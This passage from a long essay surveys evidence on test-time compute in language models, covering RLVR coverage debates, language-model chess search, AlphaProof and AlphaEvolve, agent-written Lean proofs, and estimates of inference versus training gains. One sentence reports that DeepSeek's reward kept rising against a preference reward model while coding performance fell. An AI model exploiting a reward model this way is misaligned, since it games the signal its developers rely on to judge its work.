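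*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025), an early reply, takes a more favourable view, as its title indicates. A later reply, *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* by Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), argues that falling coverage can hide new abilities. If a model gets one of eight attempts at a problem right, its chance of success is probably high enough that 256 attempts would almost certainly include a correct one. More training on that problem can't raise coverage and can narrow the range of solutions the model tries. In their runs with a 7-billion-parameter model, single-attempt accuracy on two benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7% between the fifth and twentieth passes through the training data, while coverage with 256 samples fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

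Chen, Zheng and colleagues also found that some problems the base model had failed 256 times became solvable early in training, though the model lost the ability to solve a larger number of others. But 256 failures don't prove that the base model couldn't solve a problem, since a model with a 0.1% chance of success per attempt fails all 256 attempts 77% of the time. When the researchers trained only on problems with no correct answer among eight attempts, so that the updates could only discourage wrong answers, coverage rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. Those problems would have had no effect under GRPO's formula.

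Zhang and colleagues' results count against the simplest version of the sharpening account. They sampled from the base model in a way designed to favour whole solutions that were already likely, so that a solution twice as probable as another became 16 times as probable. This helped somewhat on MATH but gave no consistent gain on the AIME, where reinforcement learning had nearly doubled accuracy. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026), however, concludes that the training changes a model's outputs without reshaping its internal representations of arithmetic errors.

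The two sides partly disagree about what it means for a solution to be "already in" the base model. Wherever the two models in Zhang's experiment preferred different tokens, the base model gave the trained model's choice a probability of at most one half. An average response has about 250 such places, so the chance that the base model would make all the same choices is below one in 10^74. It may well reach the same answer by another route, however. That is enough for someone with a perfect checker and a large compute budget, but for someone who wants a single reliable attempt, the difference between the texts is most of what training provides.

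All these experiments used fairly small open models, and some trained them only briefly. The trained model in Zhang's main comparison came from step 460, while DeepSeek trained a far larger model for 10,400 steps. The experiments therefore don't show what longer training does to frontier models. They do suggest a conflict between two ways of using test-time compute, because training can eliminate the occasional successes that repeated sampling and verifier search depend on, as *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) points out.

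### The verifier moves into training

A long chain of thought needs no list of legal moves and no separate value function at test time. It also needs no simulator beyond the text itself, as long as the task is to work out an answer and not to act in the world. The model still has to evaluate whether an approach is promising, but it does so as it writes, in ways that training has shaped by rewarding good final results.

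The verifier is still necessary, but mainly during training. DeepSeek had to grade millions of outputs correctly, and it left mathematical proofs out of its training questions because they are hard to check. For writing and similar tasks, it had to use a reward model trained on preferences. With too much training against that model, the reward kept rising while performance on programming problems fell. DeepSeek therefore used preference rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of R1's final stage.

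A faulty verifier can do more damage during training than at test time, when accepting a wrong answer affects only one question. Rewarding a wrong answer reinforces whatever produced it, which then affects the model's answers to other questions.

The model can also work on questions whose answers nobody can check, if the habits it learned on checkable ones carry over. OpenAI's early evidence on this was mixed. People who compared anonymous responses preferred o1-preview to GPT-4o by a large margin in data analysis, programming and mathematics, but not on some natural-language tasks.

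## Do the gains seen in games return where answers can be checked exactly?

If search transfers badly from games to language because language lacks an exact simulator and a reliable verifier, search should work much better in domains that have both. Board games written as text, formal proofs and programs that can be scored automatically come close, and developers have tried search in all three.

### A language model that plays chess

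*Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* (Schultz, Adamek and colleagues, 2024) trained one language model to serve as policy, value function and simulator. Given a position as text, the model lists the legal moves with an estimated chance of winning for each. Given a position and a move, it writes the next position. It has 2.7 billion parameters and learned only from game records, so it can't hold a conversation. It updated the board correctly in practically every position from a set of chess puzzles, and in 99.6% of randomly generated positions that would never occur in normal play.

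Schultz and colleagues then ran Monte Carlo tree search with the model in place of the rules. Hex was an exception, because the model had not learned to track its positions well enough, so a game engine supplied the rules there. Playing strength rose with the search budget in all four games:

| Simulations per move | Chess | Chess960 (shuffled starting positions) | Connect Four | Hex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
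| None | 2,923 | 1,278 | 98 | 713 |
| 100 | 2,988 | 1,377 | 342 | 884 |
| 250 | 3,088 | 1,432 | 428 | 1,002 |
| 500 | 3,131 | 1,506 | 445 | 1,048 |
| 1,000 | 3,157 | 1,561 | 499 | – |
| 2,000 | 3,209 | 1,602 | – | – |

These are Elo ratings, and each column has its own scale. The Connect Four and Hex gains are slightly overstated because the versions without search chose moves by a cruder method, which lowered the chess version's rating by 48 points.

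So search helps a language model once it has the missing parts, but much less than it helped AlphaGo Zero. The chess gain of 286 points averages 26 per doubling of computation, compared with about 160 in Go. One likely reason is that the model learned its values from Stockfish, which searches before it evaluates a position, so the network already contained much of what search could add.

Matching the 286-point gain without search would still take a much larger model. A version with 1 billion parameters was 55 points weaker than the full model when both played without search. If every 2.7-fold increase in size kept adding 55 points, the model would have to be about 175 times larger. That is in the same range as the factors measured in flop hold'em and Hex, but the estimate extrapolates from only two models, and the larger one also trained for longer.

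In a second experiment, Schultz and colleagues trained the model to write out the search itself, without any outside program during play. They fine-tuned it on search trees written as text, including the evaluations and how they carry back to the root. The model's rating rose with the size of the tree, up to the largest tested, which considered four moves per position and looked two moves deep. In one position the model first preferred a move to d6, then looked a step further and found the only winning move, a capture on g6.

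This is closer to o1's chain of thought than the outside search is. But the model learned the procedure from trees that Stockfish had labelled, while DeepSeek's R1-Zero was trained only with rewards for its final answers and format. Schultz and colleagues leave open how to build a comparable value function for general conversation.

### AlphaProof's search in Lean

Mathematical proof is much closer to ordinary reasoning than chess is, and the proof checker Lean gives it exact rules. A proof in progress consists of known facts and goals still to be proved. The user enters a tactic, a short command that might apply a theorem or split a goal in two. Lean either rejects the tactic or carries it out and shows the remaining goals, so it can simulate single steps as well as verify finished proofs.

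AlphaProof, which Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, describe, applies AlphaZero's method to Lean. A network with 3 billion parameters reads the current goals, proposes tactics and estimates how many more tactics the proof needs. If the estimate is T, the search gives the state a value of 0.99^(T−1), which is 1 when one tactic remains, 0.91 for ten and 0.37 for a hundred. PUCT then chooses where to look next, with three changes:

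- Lean accepts an unlimited variety of tactics, so the program samples six at each state and treats those as the legal moves. It samples six more if the search keeps returning to a state, which under the published settings first happens after about 2,150 visits. A step that the network missed at first can therefore still enter the tree.
- When a tactic splits a goal into parts, all of them need proofs. The search favours the part that looks hardest, since finishing the easy half is pointless if the other half is unprovable.
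- The program never commits to a step. It can restore any earlier state exactly, so it keeps a single tree for the whole attempt.

A language model translated about 1 million problems into some 80 million Lean statements to train the network. AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove these statements, and the network learned from every success. Even a mistranslated problem was useful, because it was still a definite statement that AlphaProof could try to prove or disprove.

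DeepSeek had tried to build the same cycle of search and training in ordinary language and had given up, but the cycle worked in Lean. This is the best evidence that the lack of a simulator and verifier was a large part of DeepSeek's trouble, although the two projects differed in many other ways, including the amount of training data.

The scores show how much it helped to use more computation on each problem. The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) set contains 258 past problems, none of them in geometry, and the Putnam set contains 189 problems from an American undergraduate competition. A TPU is one of Google's AI chips.

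| Average computation per problem | All IMO | Algebra | Number theory | Combinatorics | Putnam |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search, 2 TPU minutes | 33.2% | 44.8% | 38.6% | 11.2% | 27.9% |
| Search, 12 TPU hours | 43.7% | 53.1% | 61.3% | 13.5% | 39.4% |
| Training on variants, 50 TPU days | 53.9% | 67.9% | 70.3% | 17.6% | 45.5% |
| Training on variants, 500 TPU days | 58.3% | 72.6% | 75.7% | 20.3% | 56.1% |

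Searching 360 times longer raised the share of IMO problems solved by 10.5 percentage points, a steady but modest gain of about 1.2 points per doubling. Training mattered more. The final network solved about 30% of the problems with only 300 simulations each, a level that earlier versions could not reach even with far more search.

The gains from a larger budget also differ widely between subjects, although Lean checks all of them equally strictly. The largest budget raised results in number theory by 37 points over the smallest, but in combinatorics by only nine. AlphaProof probably had far fewer good practice problems in combinatorics, which may explain the difference. In a test on 50 IMO problems, the translating model got 81% of the algebra statements right at the first attempt but only 33% of the combinatorics ones. An exact checker makes search possible, but the search also needs a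 network that proposes useful steps.

### Training on a single problem

The lower two rows of the table come from a method that AlphaGo Zero lacked. When search fails to solve a problem, a language model writes hundreds of thousands of variants of it, such as special cases, generalisations and possible lemmas. AlphaProof then repeats its whole training loop on the variants and the original problem until it proves the original. This counts as test-time compute because it is used to answer a single question, but it changes the network as training does. The nearest precedent in the games is Libratus, which repaired its blueprint overnight during the match.

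Going from 12 TPU hours of search to 500 TPU days of such training added 14.6 points on the IMO problems, or about 1.5 per doubling of compute. Hubert and colleagues report results for search alone only up to 12 TPU hours, so it is unclear how much of this gain a longer search would have achieved.

At the 2024 IMO, AlphaProof solved three of the five non-geometry problems, after two to three days of this training on each. One was the hardest problem of the competition, which only five contestants solved. Another system solved the geometry problem, bringing the total to 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. The checker also helped rule out wrong answers. Some problems asked for an answer as well as a proof, so a language model guessed 500 candidates for each. AlphaProof quickly disproved 99% of the wrong ones for the first problem and 98% for the second. For the sixth, it could disprove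 only 7%.

### Programs with a score

A Lean proof passes or fails, but for some problems an automatic score also measures partial success. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind (2025) announced in May, searches for programs that maximise such a score. A language model reads some of the best programs so far and writes altered versions. An evaluator runs and scores them, and the best enter the next round. The evaluator thus partly serves as a value function, because it gives a higher score to a program that improves on the last one, even if the program is not yet good enough.

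The best-known result is a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. Volker Strassen's method from 1969, applied twice, takes 49. *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes the new method as the first improvement in that setting in 56 years. Anyone can confirm that it is correct by multiplying out the algebra.

Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, tried the system on 67 mathematical problems. It matched the best known solution for most of them and improved on several. They mostly had it write programs that search for a mathematical object, and gave each program a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best one found so far. A program can test millions of candidates in that time without another call to the language model, so conventional software does much of the searching.

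They also compared a cheap language model with one that cost 15 to 30 times as much per token. On a fairly easy problem, the cheap model needed about twice as many calls but was still several times cheaper overall. On a harder problem, about structures called Nikodym sets, it never found the most elaborate constructions. More search could make up for a weaker model on the easier problem but not on the harder one, much as repeated sampling could not help models with practically no chance of success.

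AlphaEvolve works best when small improvements to a program produce small improvements in its score, and it sometimes performs poorly otherwise. Someone also has to choose the score. Georgiev and colleagues usually set up a problem within a few hours, but *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how experts work with the system, reports that the experts spent many months finding constraints and scores that led AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. The difference may be because many of the mathematical problems came with a natural score, such as the density of a packing.

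### Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days

In August 2026, dozens of agents running on Anthropic's Claude wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Anthropic reports that the work took 11 days and about six billion output tokens. The proof has 13 million lines of Lean and uses 29,500 intermediate theorems, an average of roughly 200,000 output tokens per theorem.

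Without a checker, a proof of this length would be very hard to trust. Even if each theorem independently had a 99.99% chance of being right, all 29,500 would be right only about 5% of the time. Because Lean checks every theorem, an agent can build on another's work without rereading the proof, and errors do not accumulate. The checking also takes computation. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard, who leads a separate project to formalise the theorem, ran out of memory on his own machine and needed one with 96 processor cores to compile the proof.

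The contribution of search is harder to isolate. In early attempts, the agents lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded after Anthropic moved them to a platform called Prove2Me. DAPLab (2026), a research group at Columbia University, describes it as a single tree of mathematical statements linked by Lean proofs. Each statement depends on others that also need proofs, as in AlphaProof's tree, but the agents chose what to prove next by reading the tree, without a formula such as PUCT. The change of platform was not a controlled experiment, but it suggests that a good record of the remaining work can matter as much as more computation.

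Better models clearly contributed as well. AlphaProof needed 80,000 TPU days of training on Lean problems, whereas Anthropic used a general-purpose research model. Nobody has repeated the project with a series of weaker models, so we can't tell how much training its test-time compute was equivalent to. The same problem affects Logical Intelligence's *Aleph prover* on a smaller scale. The company raised its spending limit to $300 per problem and solved 137 of the 172 Putnam problems left unsolved by a run with a $100 limit. But it also switched to more expensive models, so the result doesn't show which change helped.

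The agents also had a known proof to follow, a published simplification of Andrew Wiles's argument, so they knew which intermediate theorems would lead to the goal. A Go player with a similar guide to a position would hardly need to search. Anthropic likewise contrasts this work with AI research on the Riemann hypothesis, which produced new mathematics.

The same is true of an even larger project that autumn. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how staff at the company Axiom Math directed dozens of agents for 24 days to formalise the classification of finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The original proof fills about 15,000 pages, and the Lean version has 43.1 million lines. According to Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, the agents started from a blueprint drawn from the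 literature but could not simply transcribe it, because the project had to resolve 34 noteworthy departures from the published record. The most serious concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, which the Lean version proves differently from the published argument.

### How close is an unfinished proof?

Lean lists the goals that remain in a proof, but it doesn't estimate how hard they are. Wiles's first proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, presented in June 1993, had a single critical gap. He worked on it for a year and nearly gave up before he found a fix. Lean would have shown one open goal for such a proof, the same as for a proof missing only a line of arithmetic.

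AlphaProof's network learned to estimate how much of a proof remained on competition problems. At the scale of Fermat's Last Theorem, agents' estimates of the remaining work were sometimes far too high and sometimes far too low. Anthropic's project timeline, *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, records that on the morning of the fifth day the agents' plan allowed one to three weeks for the rest of one major theorem. They finished it that evening. The day before, one agent had estimated that a lemma would take a few days, and another noticed that it depended on a theorem the project had estimated would take months.

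These errors did not stop the project, because the known proof still served as a guide. An open problem has no such guide, and half-finished work remains hard to judge even with a perfect checker.

### Proving the right statement

A checker guarantees that a proof establishes the formal statement, but the statement may not mean what its author intended. *…and the proof is checked in Lean*, a 2026 post by Buzzard on the Xena blog, gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. That mistake would make a proof impossible, but a mistake that makes the assumptions contradict each other makes a proof trivial, because anything follows from a contradiction. Hubert and colleagues found and corrected statements of this second kind in a standard set of competition problems.

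Stating a problem formally can take expertise. Specialists translated the 2024 IMO problems for AlphaProof by hand, and on the first day they failed to find a correct formal version of the fifth, a combinatorics problem. In the Fermat project, people wrote only the one-line goal, and a program confirmed that it matched the statement in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. The agents wrote the intermediate statements and usually checked each other's statements before trying to prove them, which caught several false ones early.

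Longer statements are much harder to check. The statement of the classification of finite simple groups relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions, including those of 26 exceptional groups, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions carefully. He considers the proof's existence the strongest evidence that the statement is right. If a faulty definition left a finite simple group off the list, the theorem would be false and Lean would not accept a proof of it. But if the theorem requires only that every finite simple group be on the list, a faulty definition that only added an extra entry could go unnoticed.

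Formal code can also prove less than readers assume. Of 290 results that OpenAI released with Lean code in October 2026, Xena counts about 38 for which the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never said that it did. In one of these papers, OpenAI claims to prove Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem posed in 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary, so Lean has not checked the main result.

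## How large have the gains in language models been, and where are they small?

Comparisons between language models show much smaller gains from test-time compute than the factors Brown quotes for games. Most estimates are around a factor of ten, meaning that a model that thinks for longer does about as well as one that answers immediately but has had ten times the training. The estimates vary a lot between tasks, and several don't separate the effect of longer thinking from the effect of new training.

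### Against a model 14 times larger

A developer with spare computation can train a larger model or let a smaller one work longer on each question. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2024) compared these options on 500 MATH problems, testing Google's PaLM 2-S*, given extra time on each question, against a model with about 14 times as many parameters that answered each question once.

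The smaller model could use its extra computation to write a series of revisions, after being fine-tuned to correct its own work, or to search over the steps of a solution, guided by a process reward model. Snell and colleagues sorted the problems into five levels by how often the model solved them, and chose the settings that worked best at each level. The model did best on easy problems when it kept revising one answer, while harder problems often needed both revisions and fresh attempts. Choosing the settings this way could beat best-of-N with as little as a quarter of the computation.

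A larger model costs more to train and more to run, so a fair comparison lets the smaller one spend the whole difference on thinking. Training a model with N parameters takes about 6N operations per token, and generating text takes about 2N. If the larger model has M times as many parameters, the smaller one can use

M + 3(M − 1) / R

times its normal computation on each question. Here R is the number of tokens that the model will generate in use, divided by the number in its training data. With M = 14, the formula gives a factor of 258 for R = 0.16, 63 for R = 0.79 and 16 for R = 22, the three cases that Snell and colleagues tested. A company that expects heavy use can therefore afford much less extra thinking per question.

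The smaller model won on easy problems, and usually on those of medium difficulty when R was low. The larger model was often better on the two hardest levels or when R was high. On the hardest problems, extra computation helped very little. The training equivalent was therefore above 14 on easy problems and below 14 on the hardest ones. The result on easy problems is in line with the thirtyfold figure that Cobbe and colleagues had measured with a trained verifier.

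Some details of the design favoured the smaller model. It had special training in revising its answers, while the larger one gave a single answer to each problem rather than taking a majority vote over several. Sorting the problems by difficulty took 2,048 samples of each, eight times the largest budget in the comparison, and Snell and colleagues did not count that computation. They also used the correct answers to sort the problems in this comparison.

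The weak results on hard problems matter for Brown's argument, because he expected people to pay for long computation mainly on very hard problems. But "hard" in this experiment means hard for PaLM 2-S*. With a better model, some problems move from the hardest level to the middle ones, where thinking for longer starts to help. That agrees with Brown's view that a model has to be fairly capable before it can benefit from more computation.

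### What reasoning training was worth

Snell and colleagues did their work before o1 came out. Almost a year after its release, Anson Ho and Arden Berg estimated the gain from o1's new kind of training in Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the scores of OpenAI's GPT models as a function of pre-training compute. They then used the curve to estimate how much pre-training compute a model like GPT-4o, which answers at once, would have needed to match o1.

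Ho and Berg estimated that reasoning training improved GPT-4o's score on the science questions of GPQA Diamond as much as using about nine times the training compute would have. The reasoning training itself had probably added less than 20% to that compute. They made the same estimate for two Anthropic models, assuming that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training. The results ranged from 1 to 100 times the compute, with a central estimate of about ten.

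These figures are rough. Nobody has trained GPT-4o with nine times as much compute, and for much larger factors there wouldn't be enough text. The curve is based on few models. It also attributes all the progress between successive GPT models to compute, although their developers were also improving their methods. Epoch AI points out that this could make the estimates too low.

### Was it the training or the thinking?

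A reasoning model has had extra training and writes much more before answering than its predecessor. Claude 3.7 Sonnet can answer with extended thinking switched off, which seems to offer a way to separate the effects of these two changes. When Ho and Berg switched it off, about half of the gain over the predecessor remained, and they attributed that half to the training.

However, the model still wrote two to three times as much as Claude 3.5 Sonnet with its thinking switched off. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, corrected for this by comparing the two models at equal length. He drew a line through the newer model's scores at different lengths and measured how far below it the older model fell. He credited that gap to training and the rest of the improvement to longer answers:

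| Test | Gain at equal length | Gain from longer answers | Share from longer answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, hardest level | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| Mock AIME | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

Ord concludes that most of the gain came from longer answers. His arithmetic is sound, but the split depends on whether the training or the longer answers are added first. He adds the training first, then lets the model write up to 30 times as much. Suppose instead that the untrained model first got 30 times as much computation, and that majority voting raised its MATH score by 8 points (an invented figure). The training would then account for the other 26 of the 34 points, and the share from longer answers would fall from 82% to 24%.

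Neither order is correct, because most of the gain comes from combining the training with longer answers. A model without the training can't make good use of a very long chain of thought, and the training has much less effect if the model must answer briefly. Any division of the gain into two shares is therefore partly arbitrary. Ord's division is still useful in practice because it shows how much of the improvement a user loses by refusing to pay for longer answers.

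More reinforcement learning can replace longer thinking, but it seems to take a much larger increase in compute to get the same gain. OpenAI left the numbers off the compute axes of its o1 charts, but Ord estimates in *How Well Does RL Scale?* that each axis spans about a hundredfold range. On that reading, 100 times more thinking raised accuracy on the AIME from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times more reinforcement learning raised it only from 33% to 66%. Going from 20% to 80% by training alone would take 10,000 times more reinforcement learning. A later OpenAI chart fits this estimate, with a 10,000-fold increase raising the score from about 26% to 88%.

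Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that Ord's slopes come from a few points on charts with unlabelled axes. Better methods can also change the slope. In one set of small experiments, a newer form of reinforcement learning improved more than twice as steeply with compute as GRPO did. OpenAI had little reason to make reinforcement learning efficient while it was a small part of the total training cost.

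Ord calculated in October 2025 that reinforcement learning had already grown about a millionfold while at most doubling the total cost of training. Another millionfold increase would multiply the total cost by a million, so he expected gains at so little added cost to end soon.

### Scores against tokens

A model's benchmark score depends on how long the model works, so we learn little about a model from a single score and more from a curve of score against computation.

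Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, plotted results from many models on several benchmarks, averaging the ten best scores in each range of token use. The curves flatten at high token counts for models from every half-year he examined, including the latest. Newer models score higher with the same number of tokens, so progress since o1 has not come only from longer answers. On most benchmarks, the number of tokens at which scores peak has also grown.

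Ruiloba Portilla also grouped the models by training compute. To score 70% on GPQA Diamond, models in one group needed about 111,000 tokens, while models with a tenth of the training compute needed 1.6 million. He describes this as a difference of 1.4 orders of magnitude, or 25-fold, but his numbers give a ratio of 14. The ratio of 14 is very close to the one Jones measured in Hex, where ten times more training replaced about 15 times more search. A token from a smaller model also takes less computation, so making up for less training with more thinking may take less extra computation than the token counts suggest.

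This comparison uses only one score on one benchmark, and the two groups contain different models from different companies. Earlier estimates are similar but less precise. In 2023, Villalobos and Atkinson offered a rule of thumb that using 10 to 100 times more inference compute could cut training compute about tenfold. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* quotes their warning that no precise figure holds for all techniques and domains. Snell and colleagues add that much of the earlier work on this tradeoff in language models assumed the correct answer was already known.

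The rate also varies with the task. OpenAI released two open models together, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, and used about nine times as much compute to train the second. On SciCode, a benchmark of scientific programming, the larger model gained about five times as much from each additional token. On tau2-bench, an easier test of agents, the smaller model gained more. Ruiloba Portilla found that the larger model generally had the advantage on harder benchmarks, the same pattern Snell and colleagues had seen on MATH.

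### The figure of 1,000 to 10,000

The June 2025 notes from Latent Space give a much higher figure, with "1 unit" of test-time compute worth a model 1,000 to 10,000 times larger. The hosts don't define the unit or cite a measurement. The most likely basis for the figure is the range Brown gave for games in the same interview.

| Comparison | Extra test-time compute | Training equivalent |
|---|---|---|
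| PaLM 2-S*, easy MATH problems (Snell and colleagues) | 16 to 258 times | above 14 |
| PaLM 2-S*, hardest MATH problems (Snell and colleagues) | 16 to 258 times | usually below 14 |
| o1 against GPT-4o, GPQA Diamond (Epoch AI) | not stated | about 9 |
| Claude 3.7 against 3.5 Sonnet (Epoch AI) | roughly 30 times the tokens | about 10 (range 1 to 100) |
| Models grouped by training, GPQA Diamond (Ruiloba Portilla) | 14 times the tokens | 10 |
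| Podcast notes (Latent Space) | "1 unit" | 1,000 to 10,000, no measurement |

If every tenfold increase in training is worth 14 times more thinking tokens, matching the podcast's figure would take about 3,000 times more tokens for a factor of 1,000 and about 40,000 times more for a factor of 10,000. Ord's essay for Forethought uses a less generous rule, in which each order of magnitude of inference counts as 0.7 orders of magnitude of pre-training. By that rule, the same factors would take about 20,000 and 500,000 times more computation.

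Developers have already tried increases of that order. According to Forethought, OpenAI ran o3 on the ARC-AGI puzzles with 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini, its smallest reasoning model. If the two rules held over such a range, that would be equivalent to between 600 and 3,000 times more training. But o3 is also a better model than o1-mini. Scores rose from about 8% to 88%, and only the last 12 points of that rise came from differences between versions of o3. So the podcast's figure is not absurd for the most expensive runs, but nobody has measured it, and it is about a hundred times too high for ordinary use of a reasoning model.

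### From seconds to weeks

Brown told Latent Space in June 2025 that models could think for about 15 minutes, and that his team was working to extend this to hours and days. In his 2026 lecture, thinking times ranged from seconds for o1 to days or weeks for systems of agents. The formal proofs of 2026 were at the long end of this range, taking 11 days for Fermat's Last Theorem and 24 days for the classification of finite simple groups.

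If o1 typically thought for 30 seconds, 11 days is about 30,000 times longer. But clock time is a poor measure of computation, because dozens of agents worked on each of these proofs at once and spent some of the time waiting for software to run. Faster chips also produce more tokens in the same time.

Newer models also need fewer tokens to do the same work. In April 2025, o4-mini used about 43 million output tokens to score about 27% on FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million to reach the same score, according to Epoch AI. Thinking times have still grown because people give models larger tasks.

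### The Riemann hypothesis

Brown gave the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that bears on how often prime numbers occur, as one example of a question worth an enormous amount of inference. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had proved it with Claude. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that Alpöge released 17 million lines of Lean and no conventional paper. Independent mathematicians confirmed the next day that several proof checkers accepted every step.

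Grey Enlightenment's *You couldn’t have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan* (2026) points out that Alpöge has not said how much of Anthropic's computing infrastructure he used. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) says the Claude models were internal, so they have no public price.

The Fermat project produced about 460 output tokens for every line of its finished proof. At that rate, writing 17 million lines would take nearly 8 billion tokens. Assuming a price of $25 per million tokens, this would cost about $200,000, as much as 20 million of the penny queries that Brown described in 2023. This rough estimate excludes everything the agents read and the work of finding the proof, which may have taken far more. Even ten times $200,000 would be small beside the $50 million that Brown thought a model cost to train in 2023.

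Two months earlier, OpenAI gave more detail about another famous problem, the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for the smooth motion of a fluid can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced that an internal system had proved that they can. According to the company's timings, quoted in Willison's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the agents found their solution about 88 hours after the first of them started, and writing and checking the Lean version took another 17 hours. A headline in the publication that Williams writes for put OpenAI's spending in the millions.

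The 88 hours may not reflect everything the result required. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, of New York University, had spent almost a year on related work with the help of Claude and OpenAI's Codex, and OpenAI began its effort after hearing rumours of a breakthrough. Buckmaster asked whether the company's model had been trained on their Codex sessions. OpenAI told him the model did not look up user data, but he says he got no answer about training.

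OpenAI set its agents to work on all the open Millennium Prize problems, including the Riemann hypothesis. The system solved one great problem in four days, but OpenAI announced no proof of the Riemann hypothesis from the same campaign, although proofs of both can be checked exactly.

These proofs bear out Brown's hope that some questions would justify far more computation than an ordinary query. They don't show how much extra training would match that computation, because nobody has reported giving an older Claude model the same problem with a thousand times the computation, and Alpöge's contribution is unclear. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) devotes a section to how much he mattered.

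### What longer thinking costs

Ord notes that the first reasoning models cost perhaps 1% more to train than their predecessors and up to 30 times more to run at full length. He considers this a heavy burden because the leading companies already spent more on running models than on training them.

How heavy the cost burden is depends on how long a given ability stays expensive. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of a given ability falls very roughly five- to tenfold a year. At the faster rate, a task that costs $50,000 when a model first manages it would cost $5,000 a year later and $500 the year after that. Ruiloba Portilla finds a median fall of 73-fold a year in the cost of reaching given scores on one index of benchmarks, so the rate is very uncertain. Epoch AI adds that small models trained to imitate larger ones tend to look better on benchmarks than they are in general use. Falling prices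 help only users who can wait, since the best available answer today is still expensive.

Gains are harder to measure when tasks get longer. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Ord objects that the well-known charts by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, show how long a task agents can complete but not what the work costs. Suppose an agent spends $1 on a task for which a person would charge $100, and a later agent spends $10 on one for which a person would charge $1,000. The later agent used ten times as much computation to do ten times as much work.

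Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* proposes using the term "inference scaling" only when the cost of a task rises relative to what a person would charge for it. By that definition, the example involves no inference scaling. A LessWrong essay, *AI's capability improvements haven't come from it getting …*, applies the same idea to METR's data. Successive frontier models complete longer tasks half the time, but the cost of tasks at those lengths has not risen relative to human labour. With spending on each task capped at 1/32 of the human cost, the task length still doubled about every three months, barely slower than without the cap.

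This is good evidence that agents have not progressed just by spending more for the same work. It doesn't contradict Ord's finding about Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which concerns a fixed set of questions on which the newer model wrote far more than the older one. Long agent tasks require many steps however good the model is, while a model that finds the solution immediately can answer a competition problem in one line.

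Time may be a harder limit than money. Brown told Latent Space that researchers can run some experiments in parallel but often need the result of one before they can design the next. In a year, a laboratory could in principle run 175,000 three-minute tests in a row, but only 17 three-week tests. He called this perhaps the strongest argument that progress will take a long time. The delay is worse in drug discovery, because more thinking doesn't shorten the wait to see whether a treatment extends people's lives.

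### Questions on which thinking helps little

Reasoning models do better than their predecessors on most benchmarks. Epoch AI compared pairs of models across its collection of benchmarks and found practically no improvement on about a tenth of them, and gains of more than five percentage points on most of the others. But the collection isn't a fair sample of what people do with language models. Benchmark questions tend to have short, checkable answers, and reasoning models are trained on questions of this kind.

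The benchmarks with little or no gain included a test of creative writing and GeoBench, in which a model has to work out where a photograph was taken. The GeoBench result is surprising because Brown told Latent Space that thinking certainly helps in GeoGuessr, a game with the same task. He was discussing o3, which had beaten very strong human players, while Epoch AI averaged over several models. Perhaps a model has to notice the right details in a picture before it can reason from them.

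A model that miscounts the objects in a picture will usually reason from the wrong number, however long it thinks. To correct the count, it would have to look at the picture again, and writing more text does not necessarily make it do so. Even so, Epoch AI found that reasoning models did notably better, on average, on VPCT, another benchmark that uses images.

Extra computation also helps little when a model has never learned the fact it needs, as in Brown's example of the capital of Bhutan. This matters less if the model can search the web, because it can use the extra computation to find the fact.

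Longer thinking can also make answers worse. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025), Gema and colleagues constructed tasks on which accuracy falls as models reason longer. In one kind of task, the model must count the fruits of a person who has an apple and an orange, but the question includes an irrelevant probability about the apple's variety. Claude models became more distracted by such details the longer they reasoned. The researchers designed these tasks to provoke failures, so the results don't show how common the harm is.

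Results on ordinary benchmarks hint at the same effect. In most of the half-years that Ruiloba Portilla examined, the models that used the most tokens did not get the highest scores. That could mean that too much reasoning lowered their scores, or only that some weak models use many tokens. Comparing one model with itself at several settings would distinguish the two explanations.

### Deep Research

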